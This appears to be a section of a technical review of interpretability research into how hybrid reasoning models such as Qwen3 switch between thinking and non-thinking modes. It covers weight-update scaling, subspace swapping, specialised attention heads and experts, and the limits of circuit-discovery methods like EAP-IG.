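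Similarity to thinking mode does not show where the extra accuracy comes from, because a model that had learned new ways to solve problems might also write longer answers and check them more often. Zhu and colleagues tested their explanation further by changing the weights, the activations and individual heads.

### Scaling up the weight update

Training changes the weights from $W_0$ to $W_0 + \Delta W$. If the update $\Delta W$ points towards thinking mode, scaling it up should make the model behave more as it does in that mode. To test this, Zhu and colleagues multiplied the update by a factor $c$ and, without further training, tested the model with weights $W_0 + c\,\Delta W$ in non-thinking mode.

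The scaled models began to write a closing think tag in non-thinking mode, where the prompt has already closed the block. The original model never did this. With the update from step 67, the tag appeared in 6% of responses at $c$ = 1.5 and in 51% at $c$ = 3. Across all the scaled models, 443 responses contained the tag, each exactly once, and none contained an opening tag. The closing tag typically came 91% of the way through the response, compared with 92% in ordinary thinking mode. The text after it most often began with "To solve the problem, we are given", which is also the most common opening of a final answer in thinking mode.

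The models closed a thinking block they had never opened, and they closed it at the right point. The training reward did not depend on the tag, so this is hard to explain if the models learned a new skill that only looks like thinking. It is much easier to explain if the update brings back the original model's thinking behaviour, including its habit of closing the block before the answer.

Accuracy also rose, peaking at 72% at $c$ = 3, then fell to 42% at $c$ = 5 as more responses ran out of tokens. It never exceeded the 74% of thinking mode, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that the update draws on an existing ability. This evidence is weak because each setting had only 180 responses, too few to detect a small improvement over thinking mode, and 18% of the responses at $c$ = 3 did not finish.

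The update from step 15 makes a stronger case. On its own it barely helped, giving an accuracy of 19%, but multiplying it by seven raised accuracy to 68%. Fifteen steps of training are unlikely to teach a model to solve competition problems, but they may be enough to find the direction in which an existing ability lies. Zhu and colleagues warn that they tried the factors on the same 90 problems, so the best scores benefit from selection, and that models at large $c$ are far outside anything that training would produce.

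### Swapping an eight-dimensional subspace

Scaling exaggerates the update, so Zhu and colleagues tested what the trained 8B model depends on by swapping part of its activations with the original model's while it generated text.

They first defined a think subspace at each layer, using only the original model and 128 training questions. As before, they ran the model on the same answers after each of the two prompts. The subspace consists of the average difference between the two sets of activations and seven further directions, which capture the largest remaining differences at individual tokens. It therefore covers eight of the 4,096 dimensions in Qwen3-8B's residual stream.

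One model then writes a response while the other processes exactly the same tokens. At every position, and at the output of every layer except the last, the experimenter replaces the writing model's activations inside the subspace with those of the other model:

$$h_{\text{writing}} \leftarrow h_{\text{writing}} + QQ^{\top}(h_{\text{other}} - h_{\text{writing}})$$

The matrix $Q$ holds the eight directions, and multiplying the difference by $QQ^{\top}$ keeps only the part that lies in the subspace they span. In the two-number example, if the subspace were just the first number, swapping in the original model's value would turn (4.5, 1.5) into (1, 1.5).

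In a new set of responses, the trained model solved 41.1% of the problems and the original model solved 18.9%, a gain of 22.2 percentage points. The next table shows what share of this gain disappears when the trained model receives the original model's values, and what share appears when the original model receives the trained model's values.

| What the experimenter swaps | Share of the gain removed | Share of the gain transferred |
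|---|---|---|
| Think subspace, 8 dimensions | 75% | 50% |
| Directions in which activations vary most, 8 dimensions | 22% | 25% |
| Random subspace, 8 dimensions | −3% | 10% |
| Think direction alone, 1 dimension | 22% | not reported |

Swapping the think subspace also shortened the trained model's responses from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens and reduced its reflection words from 13 to about 4. The second row is the strictest control because it replaces a part of the activations that varies a lot but has no special connection to the modes. Zhu and colleagues chose this comparison, the number of dimensions and the layers before seeing any AIME results. The two subspaces differed by about 21 of 180 responses, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the order is clear.

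The single think direction did no better than this control. One average direction holds only a small part of what training changed in the mode signal. This is more complicated than the steering result, in which adding one vector recovers most of thinking mode's accuracy.

Liu and Honavar obtained a larger effect with one direction. Moving nine trained checkpoints back along it by the distance that training had moved them removed 54.5% of the accuracy gain on average. Two other checkpoints had become worse and had moved away from thinking mode, and the same correction raised their accuracy. These results may differ from those of Zhu and colleagues because the two groups estimated their directions differently. Liu and Honavar averaged over different texts for the two modes, so their direction includes whatever distinguishes a page of deliberation from a direct answer. Zhu and colleagues used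 identical texts, which isolates the effect of the prompt. The interventions also differ, since Liu and Honavar subtracted a constant amount at a single layer, while Zhu and colleagues replaced a changing value at nearly every layer.

### One head in layer 18

The final test connects training to the block-reading heads. Zhu and colleagues had the original model read recorded answers in non-thinking mode and replaced one head's output at a time with the same head's output in the trained model. They then compared the resulting α with the fully trained model's.

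In Qwen3-8B, replacing head L18H19 alone produced 44% of the full shift. The next two heads, L25H28 and L20H5, produced 26% and 17%. The top head was again L18H19 in Qwen3-4B (37%) and was L19H13 in Qwen3-1.7B (54%). The figures hardly changed on 60 answers not used to rank the heads.

L18H19 also attends second most to the empty block of all heads in Qwen3-8B. In all three models, the three heads with the largest effects are among the 5% that attend most to the block, while three random heads would include 0.1 such heads on average. Training in non-thinking mode thus seems to act through the same heads that normally keep the model in that mode. After training, these heads may pass on a weaker signal that the block is closed, but replacing a head's whole output cannot show which part of it has changed.

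This head is enough on its own to produce 44% of the shift on recorded text, but that figure is not a share of a total. The effects of all the heads that Zhu and colleagues tested in Qwen3-8B add up to 2.5 times the full shift, and some are negative. As with the knockout, no one has shown that replacing this head changes what the model writes or how many problems it solves.

Head L18H19 ranks first in both the 4B and 8B models, and L20H5 is in the top three in both. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so two models trained from separate random starting points would be unlikely to match in this way. Zhu and colleagues do not explain the match. If the two models share some of their history, their results are not fully independent confirmations of the finding.

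### What base models can already do

Researchers have also studied whether models can already reason before they learn to think at length. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) compared nine pairs of models, each a base model and a reasoning model trained from it. They tried to get each base model to reason like its partner without changing the base model's weights.

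They sorted sentences from the reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 kinds by the activations behind them. One kind might be applying a known formula, and another stating an intermediate result. For each kind, they trained a vector that makes the base model more likely to continue as the reasoning model would. During generation, both models predicted the next token. When they agreed, that token became part of the answer. When they disagreed, the reasoning model's activations determined which kind of step came next, and the experimenters added the matching vector to the base model.

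Without steering, the base model Qwen2.5-32B gave a wrong answer to one problem about the largest possible coefficients of a quadratic that stays between −1 and 1. With steering, it checked its first estimate, found it too low, tried concrete values and reached the correct answer of 17.

The results depended heavily on how the reasoning model was trained to reason. For the four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, steering recovered an average of about 76% of the accuracy gap across three sets of mathematics problems, while affecting only 5% to 12% of tokens. For four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it recovered 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation also changes the abilities themselves. They acknowledge that the lower recovery may instead be because their vectors are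 worse at capturing what distillation adds.

The first version of *Base models know how to reason, thinking models learn when* (2025) tested three base and four reasoning models. It reported recovering up to 91% of the gap by steering 12% of tokens, and concluded that models acquire most of their reasoning mechanisms in pre-training. A later version tested more models and limited that claim to reinforcement learning.

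The choice of vectors mattered. In two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, choosing the kind of step at random cut the recovery from about 77% to 20–28%, and using random vectors made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. But the base model also had help from its partner, which ran alongside it and indicated what to do next whenever the two disagreed.

This supports the idea that a small signal can trigger long reasoning with machinery the model already has. It also suggests why a constant push is enough for Qwen3. A hybrid model has learned when to check a result or try another approach, so it may only need to be in the right mode, while a base model needs guidance from step to step.

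The comparison is only indirect evidence about Qwen3, however, because none of the nine pairs includes a model that can switch modes. The small Qwen3 models also learned by distillation, the kind of training for which the method recovered least. Distillation may well have given them reasoning mechanisms that their base models lacked, and the experiments with base models cannot show whether both modes use those mechanisms.

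### What the switch turns on

The knockout can locate a switch between modes, but it cannot show whether that switch activates heads used only in thinking mode. Suppose Qwen3-8B had twenty heads that were idle in non-thinking mode and checked earlier working in thinking mode. Cutting the block-reading heads off from the block might activate those twenty, and both α and R would rise. But α and R would rise in the same way if thinking mode had no heads of its own and the shared heads merely received a different signal.

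*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) proposes a hybrid model whose architecture separates the thinking and non-thinking modes. That model also needs a selector to determine which mode it is in, so the existence of a selector is not evidence that the rest of a network is shared.

The subspace experiment has a similar limit. It shows that most of the accuracy gained in training depends on eight dimensions of the residual stream at each layer, but not which later heads and feed-forward layers respond to those dimensions, or whether the same ones matter in both modes.

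Zhu and colleagues come closest to addressing this question by asking where the shift in the trained 8B model originates. Each attention layer and feed-forward layer can contribute to the shift through changes in its weights or through its old weights receiving different input. Over 99% of the shift along the think direction came from the old weights. Zhu and colleagues argue that this does not show that the model is reusing its old reasoning, because any small update whose effects spread through a large network would give a similar figure, and old weights can also perform a new computation when their input changes.

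## The view that some components specialise in reasoning

Switching a hybrid model into thinking mode might turn on components that specialise in reasoning. Several research groups have found candidates, mostly attention heads, by following a model as it learns to reason or by looking for unusual behaviour inside a think block. But nearly all studied models that always reason, so their results can show that specialised components exist, but not that a hybrid model uses them only in thinking mode.

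### Heads that appear during training

Park and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has no thinking mode. They trained it in two ways, by SFT and by GRPO, and built a new circuit for AIME problems every 100 steps. A head is "emergent" if it belongs to the trained model's circuit but not to the original model's.

SFT on a public set of long worked solutions added many heads, and most stayed to the end of training. About half had appeared by step 100. The new heads were mostly in the middle and late layers. The models DeepSeek distilled from R1 also have many new heads, but mostly in the early and middle layers.

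GRPO added only a few heads at a time, and many of the early ones later dropped out of the circuit. The number of new heads rose and fell with the accuracy reward. The final set was small and overlapped little with the heads that SFT added. Park and colleagues see this as a search, in which training adds a head and keeps it only if the reward improves. However, the link between head counts and reward is only a correlation. A head counts as part of a circuit when its edges pass a threshold, so a head close to the threshold could also come and go after very small changes in the weights.

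The contrast between the two kinds of training agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' conclusion that distillation changes a model's abilities more than reinforcement learning does, but the contrast may not hold for every model. When Park and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, SFT again added lasting heads, but GRPO also added many heads after step 500, spread over the early and middle layers. They suggest that Llama had to learn more mathematics because it started out weaker.

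None of these models is a hybrid. The small Qwen3 hybrids learned both modes by distillation, so if they follow the same pattern, they should have many lasting reasoning heads. Even then, we wouldn't know whether non-thinking mode also uses those heads.

### What happens without the new heads

A head can be in a circuit without being needed, so Park and colleagues also set the output of some emergent heads to zero, about five to ten at a time, in two distilled models that always reason. For comparison, they removed heads found only in the original model's circuit, and heads from a circuit for answering trivia questions. The table gives accuracy in percent on two years of the AIME and on the AMC, an easier American competition.

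| Heads removed | 1.5B: AIME 2024 | 1.5B: AIME 2025 | 1.5B: AMC | 7B: AIME 2024 | 7B: AIME 2025 | 7B: AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.9 |
| Emergent reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 46.6 | 78.3 |
| Heads only in the original circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 43.3 | 83.1 |
| Trivia heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

In the 1.5B model, removing the emergent heads lowers all three scores. The score falls by one problem out of 30 on the 2024 AIME, which could easily be chance because the model samples its answers at random, and by three problems on the 2025 AIME. On the AMC and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, removing the original model's heads does more damage than removing the emergent ones. The emergent heads therefore seem to matter most on the hardest mathematics, but the evidence is only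 a handful of problems.

The 7B model's results contradict the claim that reasoning depends on emergent heads. Removing these heads raises its score on the 2024 AIME from 40.0 to 53.3, or from 12 problems to 16. Park and colleagues suggest that some emergent heads may confuse the model, but removing either of the other two groups of heads raises the score by a similar amount, so the rise is weak evidence about emergent heads in particular. It may be mostly noise, or the model may do slightly better on this test after losing almost any few heads. The 7B model could also have other heads that serve the same function. In any case, the table supports a need for emergent heads only in the smaller model.

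Removing about ten of the heads that SFT added to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a much larger effect, sharply lowering every score, often to near zero. However, removing the trivia heads, which are not thought to specialise in reasoning, did the same to the distilled 1.5B model. A model that scores zero on everything may have lost a basic ability, such as writing coherent text. Removing a head shows that it specialises in reasoning only if reasoning suffers and other abilities stay mostly intact.

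Park and colleagues also made heads stronger or weaker instead of removing them. They identified the heads that emerged after 100 steps of GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, then changed those heads' output in the model as it was before GRPO. Halving the output cut the 2024 AIME score from 13.3 to 3.3, which fits the idea that hard problems depend on these heads. But it also raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems of varying difficulty, from 56 to 63. Increasing the output by 30% raised the MATH score too, to 60. If the heads simply supplied reasoning ability, halving and increasing their output should have had opposite effects.

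### Heads that keep reasoning short

Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) took a narrower approach in *ThinkEdit*, looking for heads that affect how long a model reasons. They used three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion weights, all of which always reason. These models sometimes write very short think blocks, and when they do, their accuracy is much lower, by about 20% on the hardest MATH problems.

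The researchers collected the models' responses to 1,000 GSM8K problems. They averaged the residual stream over think blocks of more than 1,000 tokens and over those of fewer than 100, and took the difference. This gives a direction from short to long reasoning at each layer. A head's score is the amount by which its average output in short think blocks points the opposite way:

$$\text{score}(h) = -\,\bar{C}^h \cdot \hat{v}$$

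Here $\bar{C}^h$ is what head *h* adds on average to the residual stream, and $\hat{v}$ is the direction towards long reasoning, scaled to length 1. If $\hat{v}$ is (0.6, 0.8) and a head adds (−1, −2), its score is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, so it pushes strongly towards short reasoning.

Only about 2% of heads, mostly in the middle layers, had high scores. Sun and colleagues edited the output weights of these heads to remove the part that points towards short reasoning. In the example, the head would then add (0.32, −0.24), which has no component along $\hat{v}$. The edit changed 0.1% of the model's weights. Accuracy rose by 5.44% on responses with short reasoning and by 2.43% overall.

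These heads hold reasoning back, as the block-reading heads of Qwen3 seem to do. However, they act inside an open think block, while the Qwen3 heads respond to a closed one, and it is unknown whether the two groups overlap in a hybrid model. When Sun and colleagues steered the models towards longer reasoning on GSM8K, accuracy rose by 10% in the 8B model but fell by 10% in the 1.5B model. A head that controls length may therefore have little to do with how well the model reasons.

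### Heads that return to key sentences

Long reasoning also requires a model to find the important parts of what it has already written. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that do this in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, another model that always reasons.

In one of the researchers' problems, the model has to work out how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. Its reasoning contains plans, such as counting the 4s in the units place first, then many lines of calculation, and expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." Most heads spread their attention fairly evenly over earlier sentences, but those the researchers call receiver heads concentrate on a few.

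To find receiver heads, the researchers calculated how much attention each sentence gets from sentences at least four places later. For each head, they then measured the kurtosis of these values, which is high when a few values are far above the rest. Heads that scored highly on half the problems also tended to do so on the other half (a correlation of 0.67). These heads gave the most attention to plans, doubts and checks, and little to calculations.

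Training for reasoning may have sharpened this behaviour. Bogdan and colleagues gave the same text to the base version of the 14B model and found that its receiver heads were less selective. The most-attended sentences got up to 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base model. The team found no such difference for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, though, and describes the conclusion as tenuous.

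Their ablation has a better control than Park and colleagues' because, for each receiver head they removed, they removed a head from the same layer in the comparison condition. They ran the model 16 times on each of 32 MATH problems, and the intact model solved 64.1%.

| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| 256 of 1,920 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
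| 512 of 1,920 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 receiver heads or 128 other heads made no significant difference. The gap between the two kinds became significant only at 512 heads, more than a quarter of the model's heads. Receiver heads appear somewhat more important than other heads, but this falls well short of showing that reasoning depends on a small set of components. The experiment also used only mathematics problems, so the same heads could matter just as much for other tasks with long texts. In a hybrid model, a receiver head could be useful in either mode, since a direct answer can also contain plans and checks.

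### Experts tied to the opening think tag

Specialised components are easier to find in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Researchers can therefore list which experts the model uses at any point in its reasoning.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, did this for two very large models. DeepSeek-R1 always reasons and uses 8 of 256 experts per layer for each token. Qwen3-235B is a hybrid and uses 8 of 128. The researchers looked for "cognitive experts", which are active when the model writes the opening think tag and rarely otherwise. They measured this with normalised pointwise mutual information:

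$$\text{nPMI} = \frac{\log_2\dfrac{k/M}{K/T}}{\log_2\dfrac{T}{k}}$$

where:

- $M$ is the number of responses, each with one opening tag, and $T$ is the total number of tokens in them.
- $k$ is the number of opening tags at which the expert is active.
- $K$ is the number of tokens of any kind at which it is active.

Suppose 30 responses contain 300,000 tokens, and an expert is active at all 30 opening tags and at 30 other tokens. The top of the fraction is log₂ 5,000, or 12.3, and the bottom is log₂ 10,000, or 13.3, so the expert scores 0.92. An expert that is no more active at the tag than elsewhere scores 0. Wang and colleagues subtracted each expert's scores for the closing tag and the word "Alternatively" from its score for the opening tag, to favour experts involved in starting to reason.

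They then multiplied the weight of the two highest-scoring experts by 64 whenever the router picked them. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 73.3% to 83.3% on the 2024 AIME and from 63.3% to 73.3% on the 2025 AIME, or three more problems out of 30 each time. Multiplying the weight of two randomly chosen experts instead gave between 63.3% and 76.7% on the 2024 problems, depending on the multiplier. The researchers had used the 2024 problems to choose the multiplier and the number of experts, so the 2025 result is the fairer test.

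The result is weaker for the hybrid, Qwen3-235B, which stayed at 86.7% on the 2024 AIME and rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the 2025 AIME, a gain of two problems. Wang and colleagues call the cognitive expert a hypothetical construct.

Even if the gains are real, these experts may help to start reasoning but do little to carry it out. An expert that is active at few tokens besides the opening tag can change the model's internal state only at those tokens, and it affects later tokens only through attention. Strengthening such an expert might act like a clearer instruction to think. Qwen3's non-thinking prompt also contains the opening tag, as half of the empty think block, so an expert tied to the tag may well be active in both modes. The experiment doesn't settle whether it is, because the model's responses, which were 10,000 to 15,000 tokens long, came from thinking mode.

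### Heads that read the reasoning while answering

After a model finishes its think block, it must turn the reasoning into an answer. The components that do this may well be specific to thinking mode, since in non-thinking mode the block contains no reasoning to read.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, found such heads in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion weights. None is a hybrid. For each model, they picked the ten heads that attend most from the answer to the reasoning. Most were in the middle layers, such as layers 14 to 22 of the 7B model. Few of these heads were among those known to copy repeated patterns or retrieve facts from a long text.

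As the model writes its answer, these heads move through the reasoning in order. The first lines of the answer attend to the start of the think block, and later lines attend to later steps. The movement often stops near a word such as "wait", which tends to come just after the model has reached a solution. Sometimes a head follows two paths at once, apparently because the reasoning contains two solutions or a solution and a check. Attention alone does not show that the answer depends on the reasoning, so Zhang and colleagues also used activation patching. They found that changing the activations at key reasoning tokens could change the answer.

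Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, found the same forward movement in two of these models and in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the separate thinking-only version of one of the Qwen3 hybrids. They averaged over middle and late layers and did not single out heads. For each answer token $i$, they calculated the average position of its attention in the reasoning:

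$$y_i = \sum_j t_j\,\tilde{P}_{ij}$$

Here $t_j$ is the position of reasoning token $j$, from 0 at the start of the think block to 1 at the end, and $\tilde{P}_{ij}$ is the share of answer token $i$'s attention that goes to reasoning token $j$. If three-quarters of an answer token's attention goes to a reasoning token at 0.2 and the rest to one at 0.6, its average position is 0.3. In a well-ordered reading, this average rises steadily as the model writes the answer.

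Three people judged the attention patterns of R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 200 GSM8K problems. They found that the model read its reasoning in an orderly way in 162 solutions, of which 159 were correct, and in a disorderly way in 35, of which 12 were correct. They disagreed about the other three. The association is strong, but it may arise because clear reasoning is both easier to follow and more often right. Steering the models towards orderly reading raised accuracy by at most 2.6%, so disorderly reading probably explains only a small part of the errors.

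Neither attention analysis covers answers written after an empty thinking block. An attention head must always attend to something, so with no reasoning to read, these heads would have to attend to the question, the answer so far or the first token of the prompt, which many heads attend to by default. If they attend to earlier steps in the visible answer, they do the same job in both modes, but on text in a different place. If they mostly attend to the first token, they are idle in non-thinking mode and close to being dedicated thinking components. Measuring the attention of the same heads in both modes of Qwen3-8B would distinguish these cases.

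An empty thinking block also has a different effect on models that weren't trained with one. Zhang and colleagues tried using it to stop the distilled models from reasoning and found it less effective than a block containing a statement that the thinking is finished. Qwen3 responds to it reliably because the Qwen team trained it to. The ability to detect an empty block therefore seems to come from training a model to have two modes, while heads that attend to written reasoning also develop in models with only one mode.

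### Layers that close the think block

In thinking mode, a model must generate the closing think tag to end its reasoning. In non-thinking mode, the template already includes the tag, so the components that determine when to generate it are normally needed only in thinking mode.

Informal experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a hybrid model, trace the decision to stop thinking to a few feed-forward layers near the end of the network. Just before the model writes the closing tag, feed-forward layer 27 of 28 supplies about 40% of the tag's logit, the score the model converts into a probability. Eight components together supply 71%, and attention heads contribute very little. Late layers often have a large direct effect on the next token because they are the last to add to the residual stream, so these figures alone do not show that the layers specialise in stopping.

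A second experiment tests what makes the model stop. It takes the sentence in which the model states its final answer and inserts it earlier in the think block, at a point where the model could already answer correctly if forced to. The model then closes the block immediately in 94% of cases. It does so in only 8% of cases when the sentence contains a different number, and in 16% when the correct sentence comes too early in the reasoning. The model apparently stops when it has written an answer that matches one it has already worked out. Disabling the four most important feed-forward layers at the ends of sentences left the model unable to stop, though its text stayed coherent. A similar mechanism appeared in Qwen3-8B and in Magistral-Small-24B, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral.

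This is one of the few findings about a specialised function in a hybrid model. The function belongs to thinking mode, but both modes use the layers involved. Every token passes through every feed-forward layer in these models, so layer 27 also helps to produce each word of a direct answer. At most, some of the numbers inside the layer are specific to closing the block. The mechanism also seems to be available in non-thinking mode under unusual conditions, since Qwen3-8B wrote closing tags in that mode when Zhu and colleagues scaled up its weight update.

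### A model with separate feed-forward layers for each mode

*Path-Lock Expert* describes a hybrid model designed to have components that specialise in one mode, whereas researchers have to search for such components in existing hybrids. The model has two copies of each feed-forward layer, one for thinking mode and one for non-thinking mode. The two modes share everything else, including the attention heads.

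The last "/think" or "/no_think" command in the prompt determines which copies the model uses in every layer for the whole response. The two copies start out identical, so the model initially behaves as it did before the change. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 27,000 examples of long reasoning and 27,000 direct answers. Each example updated the shared attention layers and the copies for its own mode, but not the copies for the other mode. The resulting model has about 1.67 times as many weights as an ordinary model but needs no more computation per token.

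For the main test, they started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the later version without a thinking mode. They compared their design with an ordinary hybrid, which uses one set of feed-forward layers for both modes, and trained it from the same starting point on the same data. The table shows results on the 2024 AIME in non-thinking mode, including those of the original Qwen3-4B hybrid, which was trained differently.

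| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Reflection words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate feed-forward layers | 44.7% | 4,101 | 0.35 |
| Shared feed-forward layers, same data | 35.3% | 8,665 | 6.01 |
| Original Qwen3-4B hybrid | 23.3% | 12,506 | 0.17 |

In thinking mode, the two newly trained models scored almost the same, with 61.3% for separate layers and 60.0% for shared ones. They used 5.5 and 6.9 reflection words per response, respectively. The model with shared layers used almost as many reflection words in non-thinking mode as in thinking mode, although its non-thinking answers were less than half as long. The model with separate layers used almost none in non-thinking mode.

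For the 4B models, separate layers improved accuracy only on the AIME. On MATH, GPQA and MMLU-STEM (a set of science and mathematics questions), models with separate and shared layers scored within about one percentage point of each other in non-thinking mode, although separate layers made the answers shorter. The gains were broader when the starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Non-thinking accuracy was 26.0% with separate layers and 3.3% with shared layers on the AIME, 83.2% and 63.6% on MATH, and 92.2% and 59.4% on MMLU-STEM. Accuracy on GPQA did not differ.

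*Path-Lock Expert* attributes the difference to interference. When both modes share feed-forward layers, training on long reasoning also changes the weights that produce direct answers. If this is right, ordinary hybrids mix their modes largely in the feed-forward layers, which the attention-head studies mostly leave out. But the original Qwen3-4B, which shares all its weights between modes, used even fewer reflection words than the new design on all four benchmarks. Its AIME answers were about three times as long as the new design's, so its modes were not fully separated. Still, a model that shares feed-forward layers can evidently learn to leave out reflection in one mode. The comparison model's heavy use of reflection may come from how that model was trained.

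In another experiment, the researchers trained two models from Qwen3-4B-Base, one only to reason and the other only to answer directly. A single model with shared attention and separate feed-forward layers did at least as well in each mode as the model trained only for that mode. So neither mode seems to need its own attention heads to perform well, although some of the shared heads may still specialise. The test is less informative for hard problems, because models trained from this base did very badly on the AIME.

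Some reflection remained even with separate feed-forward layers, and more remained when the starting model already tended to reason at length. On the AIME, the new design used 0.02 reflection words per direct answer when it started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.35 from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and 0.39 from the original Qwen3-4B hybrid. *Path-Lock Expert* suggests that the habit survives in the shared attention layers. It could equally survive in the feed-forward layers for non-thinking mode, because these began as copies of layers that had already learned to reason at length. Testing a model with separate attention heads for each mode and shared feed-forward layers would help distinguish these explanations.

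## Whether comparing circuits can show that dedicated components are absent

Park and colleagues found no attention head that belonged only to Qwen3-8B's thinking circuit, and concluded that hybrid models have no dedicated thinking heads. That follows only if the circuit contains every head that thinking mode depends on. But a circuit leaves out heads whose connections score below a cut-off, and it can miss heads that matter only later in the response than the prompts cover. A list of heads also can't show whether a shared head does something different in each mode.

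### How a cut-off affects the number of heads

The scores in this table are invented. Attribution adds up to 1 in each mode, and a head enters the circuit if it scores at least 0.1. (Park and colleagues apply their threshold of 0.1 to edges, but the principle is the same.)

| Mode | Scores of the heads | Heads in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 0.50, 0.30, 0.12 and eight of 0.01 | 3 |
| Non-thinking | Eight of 0.12 and one of 0.04 | 8 |

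The non-thinking circuit is more than twice as large as the thinking circuit, yet only nine heads contribute in non-thinking mode, compared with eleven in thinking mode. A larger circuit may therefore mean only that attribution is spread more evenly. The published diagrams of Qwen3-8B fit this explanation, since the thinking circuit has fewer heads but denser connections among some of them.

The eight weak heads in the top row are a problem for the claim that dedicated components are absent, because any of them could be exclusive to thinking mode and none would appear in the circuit.

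The overall size of the scores matters too. If every score in the top row were ten times as large, all eleven heads would pass the same threshold. When Park and colleagues compare a model before and after training, they correct for this by scaling the importance of all heads to add up to 1. They then calculate how much each head's importance $I$ has changed:

$$E = \frac{I_{\text{after}} - I_{\text{before}}}{I_{\text{after}} + I_{\text{before}}}$$

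A head whose score rises from 0.09 to 0.11 would cross the threshold and count as new, but its $E$ is only 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. Park and colleagues report that the heads with the largest changes broadly match those that appear most often in their circuits, which somewhat supports their results on training. They did not report this measure for the two modes of Qwen3-8B. Doing so would show whether the extra heads are much more important in non-thinking mode or only just pass the threshold. They also acknowledge that the measure covers only connections that already score highly.

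### What the prompts capture

EAP-IG scores a head highly if its output differs between the clean and corrupted prompts and that difference affects the model's predictions. In Park and colleagues' examples, the two prompts differ in the opening words of the response. Reasoning models begin with phrases such as "Alright, so I need to find", and ordinary mathematics models with phrases such as "We'll use Python to help us". A head that reads only the question, which is the same in both prompts, would produce the same output for both and score zero, even if the solution depends on it.

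The circuits may therefore describe how a response begins more than how the model solves the problem. The appendix to *Thinking Sparks!* supports this possibility but does not confirm it. All its sample prompts are first lines, but it does not give the prompts' length. It also describes two ways of measuring the effect on predictions, at a single token or averaged over several, and does not specify which one the team used for Qwen3-8B.

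This could explain why the circuits differ in size. Many think blocks open with a stock phrase, and a few heads may be enough to continue it. A direct answer may reach the mathematics sooner and need more heads. The thinking circuit would then be smaller even if thinking mode used many additional heads later. Heads that return to an earlier plan and components that close the think block contribute little to the first line of a response.

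Park and colleagues accept that circuits built from prompts "demand precise setup". Researchers could make a better comparison by building circuits at several points in a long response and having the model read the same text after each mode's prompt, as Zhu and colleagues did to find the think direction.

### Faithful circuits can be incomplete

A faithful circuit is sufficient to produce the behaviour. But to claim that thinking mode has no other dedicated components, researchers also need to know that nothing important lies outside the circuit.

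*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses a second criterion, completeness, which is closer to what is needed to show that dedicated components are absent. A circuit is complete if removing it does about as much damage as removing the whole model. Suppose two heads can each find an earlier equation, but only one scores highly enough to enter the circuit. The circuit is faithful because it contains a head that can find the equation, but it is incomplete because the other head can still find it after the circuit is removed. Park and colleagues did not report completeness for either mode.

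Evidence about the faithfulness of EAP-IG circuits is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared them with circuits from ACDC, a slower method that tests edges by actually patching them. In the four larger models tested, EAP-IG circuits kept only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits with the same number of edges kept 79–99%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to be faithful. Even these larger models were small, with at most 1.4 billion weights.

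*CircuitKIT* (2026), which introduces a software package for finding and testing circuits, reports more favourable results. EAP-IG was faithful and stable on two tasks across six model families. But one circuit in Llama-3.2-1B had a perfect faithfulness score of 1.00 when the researchers tested it by patching, and 0.35 when they set everything outside it to zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) had already found that faithfulness scores change with the type of ablation and with whether researchers remove nodes or edges.

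### How much circuits change from one run to the next

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether EAP-IG finds the same circuit when the data changes slightly. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three simple language tasks. For each task, they drew 100 new datasets at random from the original examples and built a circuit from each.

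The Jaccard index measures how similar two circuits are by dividing the number of edges they share by the number found in either. The average was 0.56, a score at which two circuits of 20 edges each would share about 14. Circuits were more similar when the examples were completely new (about 0.79 on average) or the prompts were reworded (about 0.80). Circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in the smaller GPT-2, which suggests that they may also be unstable in Qwen3-8B.

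Changes in the method could matter even more. In one task, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The versions differed in how they combined scores across examples and in what they substituted for the clean activations. The circuits shared only three edges, yet they reproduced the model's answers almost equally well. Finding one good circuit therefore does not rule out a very different one that works just as well.

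Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. Park and colleagues report no such figure for Qwen3-8B, so it is unclear whether the circuits for the two modes differ more than two circuits for the same mode would. Heads are probably more stable than edges, though, because a head stays in a circuit as long as one of its edges does. The list of heads may therefore change little even when many edges change.

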